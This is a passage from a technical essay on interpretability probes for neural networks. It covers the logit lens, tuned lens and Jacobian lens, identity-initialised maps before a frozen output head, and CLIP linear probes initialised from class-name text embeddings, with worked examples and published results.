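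In one example, a text uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats it, stopping just before "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the missing word, but the word ranked poorly at that position until the very last layers. At the position where "plasma" first appeared, it stayed highly ranked through many more layers. The network may have stored the word at the earlier position and copied it across only near the end, so a low score at one position doesn't show that the network has lost the information.

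The post relies on a handful of passages inspected by eye, and warns that activations probably contain information that logits over tokens cannot reveal. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, ran a more systematic test, in which GPT-2 answered questions from several documents. The correct token typically first ranked highest in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long input, the model needed more layers to settle on the correct token after first ranking it highest.

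### Image patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and carries one vector per patch (an image token) through its layers, along with an extra vector called the class token. The head normally reads only the class token after the last block, so training doesn't directly fit it to image tokens. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) applied the head to every token after every block of seven vision transformers, using five images per class.

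They scored each token by where the correct class came in the ranking of logits:

score = 1 − (rank of the correct class, counting from zero) / (number of classes).

A token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first, and random rankings average about 0.5. The average score rose with depth in all seven models. In the last block, 60.73% of image tokens scored exactly 1 in ViT-B/32 (12 blocks) and 72.58% in ViT-L/16 (24 blocks), compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

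The lowest share, 52.09%, came from a model without a class token, even though it is the only one of the seven whose head uses the image tokens directly. Its head takes the average of those tokens and can classify it correctly even when it misclassifies many of the individual tokens.

When Vilas and colleagues blocked all attention between different image tokens in ViT-B/32, the share of tokens with a perfect score fell from 60.73% to 0.12%. So nearly all the class information that could be read from an image token depended on attention between image tokens.

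They also compared the frozen head with trained linear probes. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of ViT-B/32, using ten images per class. In some inner layers the probes classified more accurately than the head. To test whether the probe scores showed which tokens the network relied on, they removed tokens in order of score, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest, and measured the network's accuracy. If the scores tracked importance, removing low-scoring tokens would reduce accuracy much less than removing high-scoring ones. The probe scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered, but with a ranking based on the frozen head, they could remove up to 60% of the tokens without losing accuracy.

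This comparison is weaker evidence for the frozen head than it appears, because it changes both the readout and the type of score. The probe ranking used each token's own classification score. The head ranking used a gradient, which measures how much the head's loss *on the class token* would fall if the class token gave more attention weight to a given image token. Only the gradient contains information about the route from the image token to the output. A fairer test would use the same type of score for both rankings. The experiment shows that a class can be decodable from a token that matters little to the network, but not that freezing the head solves this problem.

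### What a low score means

A high score from the frozen head shows that the answer is linearly decodable in the coordinates the network uses for its output. Kongmanee notes that a low score doesn't mean the answer can't be decoded from the layer. The answer may be absent, or it may be stored at another position, in other coordinates or in a nonlinear form.

The frozen head can miss class information at an earlier layer even when the remaining layers only add a constant vector. Suppose the activation is (h₁, h₂), and the head uses h₁ as the logit for class A and h₂ as the logit for class B. At some layer, an input from class A has the activation (1, 3) and an input from class B has (0, 4), and the remaining layers always add (3, 0). The final activations are (4, 3) and (3, 4), and the head classifies both correctly. At the earlier layer it assigns both to B and scores 50%, although the two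 activations are as far apart there as they are at the final layer. A trained probe with a bias would separate them.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model, five kinds of prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of", and counted how often the frozen head ranked the correct token first. In layers 0 to 15 it never did, for any of the five kinds. Chance is also practically zero, because the head chooses from about 256,000 tokens. Billa then trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before it reached the same frozen head. On sequences such as days of the week, the corrected reading was 91% accurate by layer 5, while the uncorrected one stayed at zero until layer 18. On geography, peak accuracy across layers was 100% with the correction and 28.0% without it.

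Billa concludes that the information is present early but in a nonlinear form. His second piece of evidence is that a trained linear map made the answers readable only two to five layers earlier. But the correction network may have supplied some of the answers itself. It trained on the correct answers to 80% of the prompts, and it reached 100% on geography although Gemma gets only 60.1% of those prompts right. If several prompts ask about the same country, the correction network could learn the country from one prompt and reuse it on another. A control task would help separate what Gemma represents from what the correction network learned.

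The result also depends on the model and the task. At its best layer, the frozen head was right on 99.5% of arithmetic prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and 93.5% with Qwen2.5-7B, but on only 41.5% and 38.5% of analogies. Newer models still have the problem, as Yan and colleagues showed with Qwen3.5.

### Bias, input tokens and outlier dimensions

Belrose and colleagues measured whether the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged each token's probability over a dataset, for both the frozen head at a given layer and the model's final output. They computed the KL divergence between the two averaged distributions, which is zero if they match. An unbiased reading can still be wrong about individual inputs, because this measure compares only averages.

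In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits. At 4 bits, the lens assigns tokens one sixteenth of the probability that the model does, and at 5 bits one thirty-second, in a geometric average weighted by the model's probabilities. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models that differ in size by a factor of 75, diverge by just 0.0068 bits.

A bias this large makes it misleading to interpret the lens's probabilities as the model's changing confidence. The bias matters less when a researcher compares the same token's logit across many inputs at one layer, because a constant preference for that token cancels out.

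In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the *input* token, whereas nostalgebraist found that in GPT-2 the readings almost never looked like the input. A layer can therefore score low on next-token prediction even when the head reads it clearly, because the head is reading the current token from it.

Belrose and colleagues attribute the difficulty of reading earlier layers with the frozen head partly to a few very high-variance dimensions that appear in only some layers. In Pythia 12B, two of these dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the variation in the activations from that layer on.

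A made-up example shows how one such dimension can distort the reading. Suppose an activation has 1,600 entries of typical size 1, except for one entry of 400. Its root-mean-square size is about 10, so the final normalisation divides everything by 10. If the ordinary entries contributed a gap of 5 between two tokens' logits, that gap shrinks to 0.5. The large entry is still 40 after the division, so if the head's weights on it differ by just 0.05 between the two tokens, it shifts the gap by 2, which is enough to reverse their order.

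Researchers have tried several ways around these failures. One variant by nostalgebraist applies the network's last layer before the head, but this only partly worked on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In Belrose and colleagues' example, the readings made no sense before layer 21. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers because early readings can be poorly calibrated. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained linear map instead, since early features may lie in different subspaces from the final ones.

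Replacing the plain logit lens with trained maps doesn't always change the results much. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated one of its analyses with trained maps and found no sign of a significant effect, although this check used one seed and 100 test prompts.

In other cases a linear correction isn't enough. *LatentLens* (2026) tried to interpret the activations at image positions in language models that receive images through a separate vision encoder. The logit lens scored between 7.1% and 34.3%, depending on the pairing of language model and encoder. For the lowest-scoring pairing, a trained linear map reached only 8.9%, while the paper's own method reached 62.3%, so the low logit lens score doesn't show that the image activations are uninterpretable. On the three other pairings tested, the trained map did worse than the plain logit lens.

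### Is the frozen head more faithful, or less?

Billa argues for the frozen head because, unlike a trained probe, it cannot memorise the task. Billa also acknowledges the limitation that the score measures alignment with one particular projection instead of linear decodability in general.

His main evidence comes from steering, where a researcher adds a vector to an activation to change the model's output. For each concept, Billa took the average activation on prompts with one answer, subtracted the average on the other prompts, and added the difference to the activations on those other prompts. He then measured how much the probability of that answer rose. Across 24 concepts with matched prompts, a concept's best frozen-head accuracy predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. He found no significant correlation across the five original kinds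 of prompt, which differ in format and number of possible answers.

The correlation is useful for choosing where to steer, but it's weaker evidence that the frozen head reveals the network's internal computation. Billa measured steering success by the probability of an output token. A vector added near the end of the network travels along the residual connections to the same head that produced the accuracy score, so we should expect accuracy and steering success to agree. Information that the network uses in some other way could still matter despite a low frozen-head score.

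The argument against the frozen head is that it replaces fitting with a strong assumption. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, the assumption is that the hidden state is in the format the output layer expects. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

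In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check the assumption about format. For each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the final-layer activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, applies the resulting matrix J_ℓ before the normal output head. It needs no labels, and setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

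Each lens assigns every token a direction in activation space, so the two lenses can be compared by the cosine similarity of their directions. The similarity was close to zero in the first third of the network, climbed to around 0.7 between about 38% and 58% of the way through, and approached 1 in the last few layers. The single coordinate system that the logit lens assumes is therefore a good approximation late in this model but a poor one in the middle. The first third is harder to judge because neither lens gave meaningful readings there.

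On one prompt, the model had to work out the intermediate answer "Mars" before giving the final answer "red". The logit lens produced both words in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% depth, where the Jacobian lens already produced "color". On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered more of the steps than the logit lens, though the margin was modest on two sets. Removing the Jacobian lens's directions from the activations also changed the model's output on the multi-step prompts about twice as much as removing the logit lens's directions, so the Jacobian lens's directions were closer to the ones the model computes with.

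Trained maps did worse than the frozen head on the same test. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, tended to show the answer without the intermediate steps. The order was reversed for predicting the final output. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. A researcher who calls one reading "more faithful" therefore has to say whether it should match the model's eventual answer or the steps that lead to it.

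For the intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens outperformed both the frozen head and the tuned lens even when J_ℓ, which corrects the coordinates, was averaged over only 10 prompts.

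## A trainable map that starts at the identity

The Jacobian lens puts a calculated matrix between an earlier activation h and the network's own head. A researcher can instead train a matrix in that position. The probe then computes softmax(UAh), where U is the frozen C×d output head for C classes and d features, and A is a trainable d×d matrix. A starts as the identity, so before training the probe computes softmax(Uh), which is the fixed-softmax probe.

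The trained probe is still a linear probe, with weights W = UA. It can differ from a probe that trains W directly because some values of W may not be expressible as UA, and because training takes a different path to those that are.

### What one training step does

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to A is UᵀG, so a gradient descent step of size η changes A to A − ηUᵀG. Multiplying by U gives the change in the probe itself:

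W → W − η·UUᵀ·G.

An ordinary probe would move by −ηG. The extra factor UUᵀ is the C×C matrix of dot products between the head's rows, so classes with similar rows move together.

Suppose the head's rows for lion, tiger and lamp are (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the probe gives each class a probability of one third on a picture of a lion. One step on this picture changes the three logits in these proportions:

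| | Lion | Tiger | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training W directly | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Training A | +0.40 | +0.20 | −0.33 |

The lion picture raises the tiger logit because the pretrained head already treats lions and tigers as similar. This helps if the two classes are also similar at the earlier layer, because the probe then learns about tigers from pictures of lions. If they aren't, training on later examples has to undo the increase.

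With two classes, the factor changes only the speed of training. Predictions depend on the difference between the two rows of W, which follows the same path as in an ordinary probe that starts at U and has its step size multiplied by half the squared distance between the head's two rows.

With more classes, the speed varies by direction. If the head's largest singular value is 10 and its smallest is 0.1, training A moves W 10,000 times faster along the first direction than along the second, because the speed scales with the square of the singular value. If training stops early, the probe therefore keeps more of the pretrained head along the slow directions.

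### Which probes the map can reach

If C is no larger than d and U has rank C, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, then the map can produce any linear probe W, because setting A = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹W gives UA = W. The loss stays convex in A because W depends linearly on A, so the map introduces no suboptimal local minima.

For squared error, training A from the identity and training W from U end at the same probe. Both leave W equal to U outside the span of the training activations, and the data determine the rest. With cross-entropy on separable data and more than two classes, the endpoints can differ because gradient descent on A approaches the large-margin solution with the smallest A, which need not have the smallest W.

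If C exceeds d, the map can produce only some linear probes. Each column of UA is a weighted sum of the columns of U, so it lies in U's column space, which has at most d of the C dimensions. This can make some classes impossible to predict. For example, with three classes, two features and a head with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), the third logit is the average of the other two whatever A is, so the third class can at best tie for first. An ordinary probe could learn a separate row for that class and predict it.

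Three real sizes show both cases:

| Head | Classes × features | Weights in a new head | Weights in A | Can UA equal any W? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 × 2,048 | 2,048,000 | 4,194,304 | Yes, if U has rank 1,000 |
| Vision transformer of width 768 | 1,000 × 768 | 768,000 | 589,824 | No |
| GPT-2 small | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 589,824 | No |

For ResNet-50, the map has twice as many weights as a new head, and more than half of its degrees of freedom have no effect on the logits. The head may have rank 999 rather than 1,000, because weight decay pulls the sum of its rows towards zero. This doesn't change the predictions, since the missing direction would add the same amount to every logit. The map does save parameters for GPT-2 small, where it needs 0.59 million weights and a new head needs 38.6 million.

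Whether the restriction matters depends on the labels. If the target is the network's own final logits, they lie in U's column space. Ignoring normalisation, the least-squares prediction of those logits from an earlier activation is U times the least-squares prediction of the final activation, so a free W could do no better. If the labels come from somewhere else, the best W may lie outside the column space, and a low score could reflect the frozen head rather than the layer.

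A good score doesn't mean that A has recovered how the network changes its coordinates, either. In the earlier example, the two-dimensional head uses only h₁ while the classes differ in h₂. Swapping the coordinates would fix its predictions, but training from the identity doesn't produce that swap. The head ignores the second entry of Ah, so the second row of A receives no gradient and stays at (0, 1), while the first row turns from (1, 0) towards the direction of (0, 1). The probe eventually classifies every point correctly with a map whose two rows are nearly parallel.

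### A normalisation layer in between

A language model normalises activations before its head, so the probe's output is softmax(U·norm(Ah + b)) and the probe no longer reduces exactly to a single matrix W = UA. Normalisation divides each activation by its own size, which varies from input to input, and no fixed matrix can do that.

Doubling A and b now changes nothing, because the normalisation cancels the factor of two. The loss is therefore no longer convex in A. The theorem about ever-growing weights on separable data doesn't apply either, because the vector that reaches the head has a fixed length. The ranking of tokens is closer to linear than the probabilities are. Dividing all the logits for one input by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the top token would match a linear classifier's if the normalisation layer didn't also add a constant vector.

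### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens by adding two corrections to the logit lens. The first is a trained constant vector b for each layer, added because the later layers' average contribution may be far from zero and the network may rely on it. In the earlier example where the remaining layers always add (3, 0), b alone would correct the reading. The second is a matrix A, added because the covariance of the activations drifts with depth.

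Each map starts at the identity and is trained for 250 steps of gradient descent with momentum, using 262,144 tokens per step and a weight decay of 0.001. The total is about 65.5 million tokens, or more than 100 for every weight in a map of GPT-2 small's size. The maps are therefore unlikely to stay close to the identity for lack of data. They could still stay close to it in directions where the activations vary little, because training stops after 250 steps.

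Training fits the map to the model's own final output by minimising KL divergence, without using the true next token. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training doesn't reward the map for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. Like the token ranks in nostalgebraist's post, the score therefore measures agreement with the model rather than accuracy.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every reported layer, and was much less biased towards particular tokens. Training a new unembedding instead took more steps and larger batches, and often gave worse results. This may be partly because a rare token's row in a new head has to be learned from the few contexts where the model gives that token a high probability, whereas in UA the row is the pretrained one multiplied by a matrix that all tokens share. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect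 of starting at the identity, because the new head also has many times more weights.

Two other experiments tested whether the maps correct a real change of coordinates. In Pythia 12B, a map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers whose activation covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), as expected if the coordinates drift gradually. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence from the model's output.

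In the other experiment, they looked for directions that mattered to the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, erased each one from the activations, and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model. This is good evidence that the trained map didn't rely on features the model ignores, although a feature can affect the output without being the step the researcher is looking for.

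### Where weight decay pulls the map

The tuned lens formula contains A, so a reader could reasonably assume that weight decay pulls A towards zero and gradually erases the identity start. The code works differently, according to Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, who cite the file that defines the lens. It computes

x + (Vx + b),

where V is the matrix that trains. The full map is A = I + V, so pulling V towards zero pulls A towards the identity. Without any evidence from the data, the tuned lens therefore falls back on the logit lens.

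The decay pulls the map only weakly toward the identity. The learning rate falls linearly from 1.0 over 250 steps, so the rates add up to about 125. If 1.0 is the full step size, including momentum, a decay of 0.001 removes about 12% (1 − exp(−0.125)) of any deviation from the identity that the loss doesn't act on. The identity start probably affects the final map more than the decay does.

A researcher who prefers to train A itself can get the same effect by penalising A's distance from its starting value. Kauldron, a software library for training neural networks, has a function for this called *kd.optim.decay_to_init*. If A starts at the identity and is trained with plain gradient descent, this is the same as decaying V.

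Neither the identity start nor the penalty guarantees a good reading. *LatentLens* used both to train tuned lenses on language models that take images as input. With OLMo and a CLIP image encoder, the maps improved the readings at image positions in the early layers, but in layers 24 to 31, where the identity should be close to right, their readings were 31 to 44 percentage points worse than the logit lens's. The training loss measures agreement with the model's output, while the evaluation measures whether the top tokens make sense for the image, so a map can improve on the loss and get worse on the evaluation. Those late layers would have looked uninterpretable if only the trained maps had been scored.

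Lawson and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, on all the layers of a language model at once. For any single token, a learned direction was often active at only one layer. This may be because the same feature points in different directions at different layers. To test this, they first passed each layer's activations through its pretrained tuned lens, and the results stayed qualitatively similar. Either the differences in direction weren't the cause, or a map trained to predict the output doesn't align the features that an autoencoder finds.

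### A scaled identity as the target

The identity can also have the wrong scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues fit a square matrix W to human similarity judgments to predict which of three images people pick as the odd one out. A softmax over the three pairwise similarities gives the probability that each pair is the most similar. As the penalty pulling W towards zero grows, all three similarities go to zero and each pair's predicted probability approaches one third, so the predictions no longer reflect how similar the images were in the network's original representation.

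Follow-up work from the same group instead penalises the distance of W from a scaled identity, aI. When W = aI, every similarity is the original multiplied by a², because W appears in it twice. The ranking of the pairs, and therefore the odd one out, is the same as in the untouched network. The scale a affects only how confident the prediction is.

The model's confidence matters because people disagree about which image is the odd one out. Repeated answers to 1,000 of the image triplets suggest that no model could match more than about 67% of individual choices. Suppose a network's three similarities are 100, 90 and 80. With a = 1, softmax gives the first pair a probability above 0.9999, which is far too confident for data this noisy. Setting a = 0.1 divides the similarities by 100, to 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and the first pair's probability falls to 0.37. A penalty towards the plain identity would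 discourage this rescaling, even though rescaling leaves every odd-one-out choice the same.

The tuned lens has less need for a free scale, because the normalisation after its map cancels the overall size anyway.

### Smaller corrections to the identity

The map's size grows with the square of the network's width, so giving every layer its own map requires many weights. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) restricts the correction to low rank. Its map is I + (α/r)BA′, where A′ has r rows, B has r columns, and α is a fixed number that scales the correction. At GPT-2 small's width of 768 and r = 64, A′ and B together have 16.7% as many weights as the full matrix.

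A′ starts at random values and B at zero, so the map begins exactly at the identity. Starting both at zero would also give the identity, but training would never change the map, because each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor and would therefore be zero.

They compared ranks on GPT-2 small after 1,000 training steps, by the average KL divergence from the model's output over 12 layers (lower is better):

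| Rank r | Share of full map's weights | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.799 |
| 32 | 8.3% | 0.696 |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.600 |
| 128 | 33.3% | 0.574 |
| 384 | 100% | 0.539 |
| Full matrix | 100% | 0.543 |

The lead of rank 384 over the full matrix is within the noise, because retraining the full matrix with three seeds gave divergences between 0.039 and 0.049 at the final layer. A map that starts at the identity has no random starting weights, so this spread presumably has another source, such as the order of the training data. Repeated runs are therefore still needed with an identity start.

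A map trained at rank 64 from the beginning came within 7% of the full map, but the full map is not itself close to the identity plus a rank-64 matrix. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the best rank-64 approximation of its deviation from the identity kept only 59% of the deviation's squared size, and using that approximation raised the final-layer divergence by 54%. Two quite different matrices therefore make nearly the same predictions, so the table does not show that the true change of coordinates is nearly low-rank.

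They explain that two maps need to agree only on activations the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. A researcher can compare the scores of two such maps but shouldn't draw strong conclusions from their individual entries. Agreement was also much weaker early in the network. At rank 64, the two maps gave the same top token 88.8% of the time at the final layer and 56.7% at layer 0.

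The savings made it possible to train 482 maps for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.3, including maps for the separate outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, which have the same width as the main activation. The identity is a less natural starting point for these outputs, since each is only an addition to the activation that the head was trained on.

### The identity map as a baseline

Yom Din and colleagues compared a learned map with the identity baseline, which passes an activation on unchanged. They ran GPT-2 and BERT on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, saved the activations at one random position in each, and fitted a linear regression from every layer to every later one. The fit minimises the squared error between the mapped activation and the real later activation. For the largest GPT-2, each row of the matrix has 1,600 weights and 9,000 examples, normally enough for a unique solution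 that doesn't depend on the starting weights.

They first measured R², averaged over the coordinates, on 3,000 new sentences. The regression scored higher than the identity throughout both networks, and in BERT the identity failed between most pairs of layers.

The identity can fail this test even when no information is lost between the layers. Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, (h₁, h₂), and a later layer holds (h₂, −h₁), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. A regression learns the rotation and gets an R² of 1. The identity gets −1, which is worse than always guessing the average, because its errors have twice the variance of the target. The gap of 2 comes entirely from the change of coordinates.

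They then applied each model's own head to the mapped activations. Precision@1 is the share of inputs on which the resulting top token matches the model's final top token. In GPT-2, the regression's Precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points above the identity's up to layer 44 of 48. In BERT, which predicts a hidden word in a sentence, the lead exceeded 17 points in most layers. The regression also had lower surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the full model gives to the top token from the mapped activations.

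For the sentence "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___", BERT's final predictions were months, such as September and November. At layer 12 of 24, the regression produced years, such as 2009 and 2008, while the identity produced "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". Across 50 sentences and every layer, a person judged 85.4% of the regression's top five tokens plausible in context, compared with 52.8% of the identity's.

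Both readings use the same activation and head, so the gap shows that some of the layer's information lies in other coordinates, not that the layer contains more information than the identity reading suggested. But a regression onto the final activation can also learn to approximate some of the later layers' computation where a linear rule can predict the result, so the gap may not be entirely a change of coordinates. At the first layer, for example, the activation contains little more than the current token, and a linear map could learn which token usually follows it. In GPT-2's early layers, the regression matched the model's top token 28% to 45% of the time, and some of those matches may come from such word-pair statistics.

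Yom Din and colleagues also use a different training target from the tuned lens. They minimise squared error, which gives the most weight to the coordinates that vary most, whether or not the head uses them. The tuned lens is trained through the head, so it needs to get right only what changes the output.

### A map from derivatives instead of training

The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has the same form as the tuned lens but gets its matrix by averaging derivatives. In a residual network, the identity appears in this matrix without anyone putting it there. If two layers remain, and D₁ and D₂ are the derivatives of what they add, a small change in the activation reaches the end multiplied by

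(I + D₂)(I + D₁) = I + D₁ + D₂ + D₂D₁.

The logit lens keeps only the identity term, I. This is a good approximation when the D terms are small, as they tend to be near the end of the network. The full method also averages the effects on later positions in the text. These effects reach later positions only through attention, so they contribute no identity term.

A trained map and a derivative can differ even with unlimited data. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, h₁ = h₂, and the later layers erase h₁ and copy h₂ into its place. A map that starts at the identity already predicts the first entry of the final activation perfectly from h₁, so training leaves it there. A least-squares fit that starts from zero would give each entry a weight of one half. Only the derivative gives all the weight to h₂, the entry that the network uses. If a researcher changed h₂ alone, the identity-start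 map would predict no change in the first entry, but the network's output would change.

The map is trained to predict what the later layers will compute, using any features that correlate with it. This is why the paper calls the tuned lens correlational, and it fits the finding that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer.

An informal replication on the two smallest GPT-2 models was less favourable to the Jacobian lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is consistent with the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens also trailed the logit lens at predicting the output through most of the model. In the GPT-2 models, the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is harder to explain because its average includes effects on later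 positions.

The replication's main fit used 30 text sequences, and refitting on 150 made little difference. Excluding the first 32 positions from the fit improved the lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold but did not change which method performed best, so a few unusual positions had apparently distorted the average. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which makes the identity a hard baseline to beat.

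## Starting a probe from a pretrained classifier's weights

With an identity start, a researcher freezes the output head and trains a map in front of it. The researcher can instead copy the head's weights W₀ into the probe and train them. If the probe takes the same features as the head, it has the head's accuracy before any training.

Copying the head's weights into the probe works only when both have the same classes. A head trained on ImageNet has a row of weights for airliners, but no separate rows for a Boeing 737 and an Airbus A320. Models that embed text as well as images avoid this problem because they can produce a row of weights for any named class.

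### Class names as weights

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose output vectors have the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with captions. For an image with vector u_i, one half of the training loss is

−log [exp(u_i·t_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_i·t_j/τ)],

where t_i is the vector of the image's own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, and τ is a learned constant. (The other half picks the right image for each caption.) This is the cross-entropy of a softmax classifier that has captions as its rows of weights.

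Replacing the captions with class names turns CLIP into a classifier for a new task. The researcher encodes phrases such as "a photo of a lion", averages the vectors for each class, and stacks the averages into a matrix W₀ with one row per class. The classifier predicts the class whose row has the largest dot product with the image vector. Researchers call this a zero-shot classifier because it needs no labelled images from the task.

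*ELEVATER* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models trained on images and text, copies these rows into a linear probe and sets its biases to zero. The probe therefore starts as the zero-shot classifier, and training on labelled images then changes it.

A probe can start from the pretrained classifier's weights either before or after CLIP's projection. In the version tested, the image encoder produces 768 features, h, and a projection P reduces them to 512, the size of the text vectors. A probe on the 512 projected features starts at W₀, while a probe on the original 768 starts at W₀P. Both give the same logits before training, since W₀(Ph) = (W₀P)h. But the second probe has 1.5 times as many weights and can use information that the projection discards. It scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher after training.

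The size of W₀ also affects the trained probe, even though multiplying all its rows by the same positive number changes no zero-shot prediction. Suppose an image vector of length 1 has dot products of 0.30 with class A and 0.25 with class B. Softmax gives A a probability of 0.51. If we multiply W₀ by 100, the logits become 30 and 25, and the probability rises to 0.993. If the image really belongs to B and the probe takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on it, the gap between the logits moves by about 0.1 with the small weights, which reverses the prediction. With the large weights it moves by about 0.2, which only reduces the gap from 5 to 4.8. Two researchers could therefore report the same zero-shot accuracy and the same text initialisation, and still get different trained probes.

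### Accuracy by number of labelled images

An ordinary linear probe doesn't use the class names, and with only a few labelled images it can be less accurate than a zero-shot classifier, which does. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 11 image datasets. The zero-shot classifier scores 65.1%. A linear probe on CLIP's image features scores 45.8% with one labelled image per class, which is 19 points lower. The probe scores 58.0% with two images per class and 68.0% with four.

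Li and colleagues compared random and text starts on 20 image datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32, whose zero-shot accuracy was 56.6%. They chose the training settings by an automatic grid search. These are the average accuracies of the probe on the 512 projected features:

| Labelled images per class | Random start | Text start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.1% | 65.4% | 7.3 |
| 20 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 1.7 |
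| 50 | 74.1% | 74.9% | 0.8 |
| All | 78.4% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

With a random start, training on five images per class gave barely higher accuracy than using the class names alone. The text start added 7.3 points, well above the reported spread across three draws of training images (2.8 points for the random start and 1.2 for the text start). At 50 images per class, the difference between the two starts was about as large as the spread.

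Part of this pattern follows from how much of W₀ the images can change. With 10 classes and five images per class, the 50 training images span at most 50 of the 512 directions in each row of W, so plain gradient descent leaves W₀ unchanged in at least 462 directions. With 50 images per class, at least 12 remain unchanged. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because a dataset with 1,000 classes has more images than features even at one image per class. The images then determine the weights, but the fit is poor because a single photograph is a poor guide to what its class looks like. In that case, a text start helps only if something, such as early stopping, keeps the weights from fully reaching that fit.

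Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole image encoder along with the classifier. With five images per class, the random start scored 29.8% and the text start 63.3%. With all the images, the text start was still 2.6 points ahead, at 80.4% to 77.8%. The loss of a fine-tuned network isn't convex, so even if the starting weights stop mattering in a linear probe with more data, there is less reason to expect the same in fine-tuning.

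They argue that a text start ensures that few-shot accuracy (accuracy with a few labelled images per class) is always better than zero-shot, because a probe trained for zero steps is the zero-shot classifier. This shows only that a researcher could do no worse by choosing not to train. Making that choice correctly requires held-out images to compare the trained and untrained probes, since a training step on five unusual photographs can reduce the training loss and still lower test accuracy. The experiments do support the weaker claim that training usually helped, since even with two images per class, the probe with a text start beat the zero-shot classifier on average.

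### Limiting how far the weights move

A more direct way to keep the start is to limit the distance that training can cover. Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023), in *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, did this for their own CLIP-like models. They write the probe's weights as W₀ + W, so that W is the departure from the text classifier, and minimise the ordinary cross-entropy subject to

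‖W‖ ≤ δ and ‖b‖ ≤ δ_b.

They use projected gradient descent, which takes a normal gradient step and then, if the weights have left the allowed region, moves them back to the nearest allowed point.

The limit prevents training from overturning confident zero-shot predictions. If image vectors have length 1, W can change the gap between two logits by at most √2·δ, and the bias can change it by at most √2·δ_b. With δ = 1 and no bias, for instance, a zero-shot prediction that leads by more than about 1.42 will stand whatever the training images are. A small δ is therefore safe if the text classifier is good, but it stops training from correcting the classifier's confident errors.

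On ImageNet, this probe's accuracy did not drop between zero and one labelled image per class. With five images per class, it was 7 points more accurate than a randomly initialised probe with tuned weight decay. With many images per class, the two probes performed similarly, and Radenovic and colleagues conclude that the zero-shot start is ineffective when there is enough data. That agrees with the results on the 20 datasets in *ELEVATER*.

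They also claim that a simple L2 penalty on the distance from W₀ doesn't improve performance, because the model then ignores the labelled images. I doubt that the form of the penalty is the cause. The loss is convex, so if ‖W‖ is the root of the summed squared weights, any solution under the limit δ is also the solution under an L2 penalty of some strength. A much too strong penalty would make the probe ignore its labels, but so would a δ close to zero. More recent results from Bensaid and colleagues also suggest that the problem was the penalty's strength.

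### How many images a class name is worth

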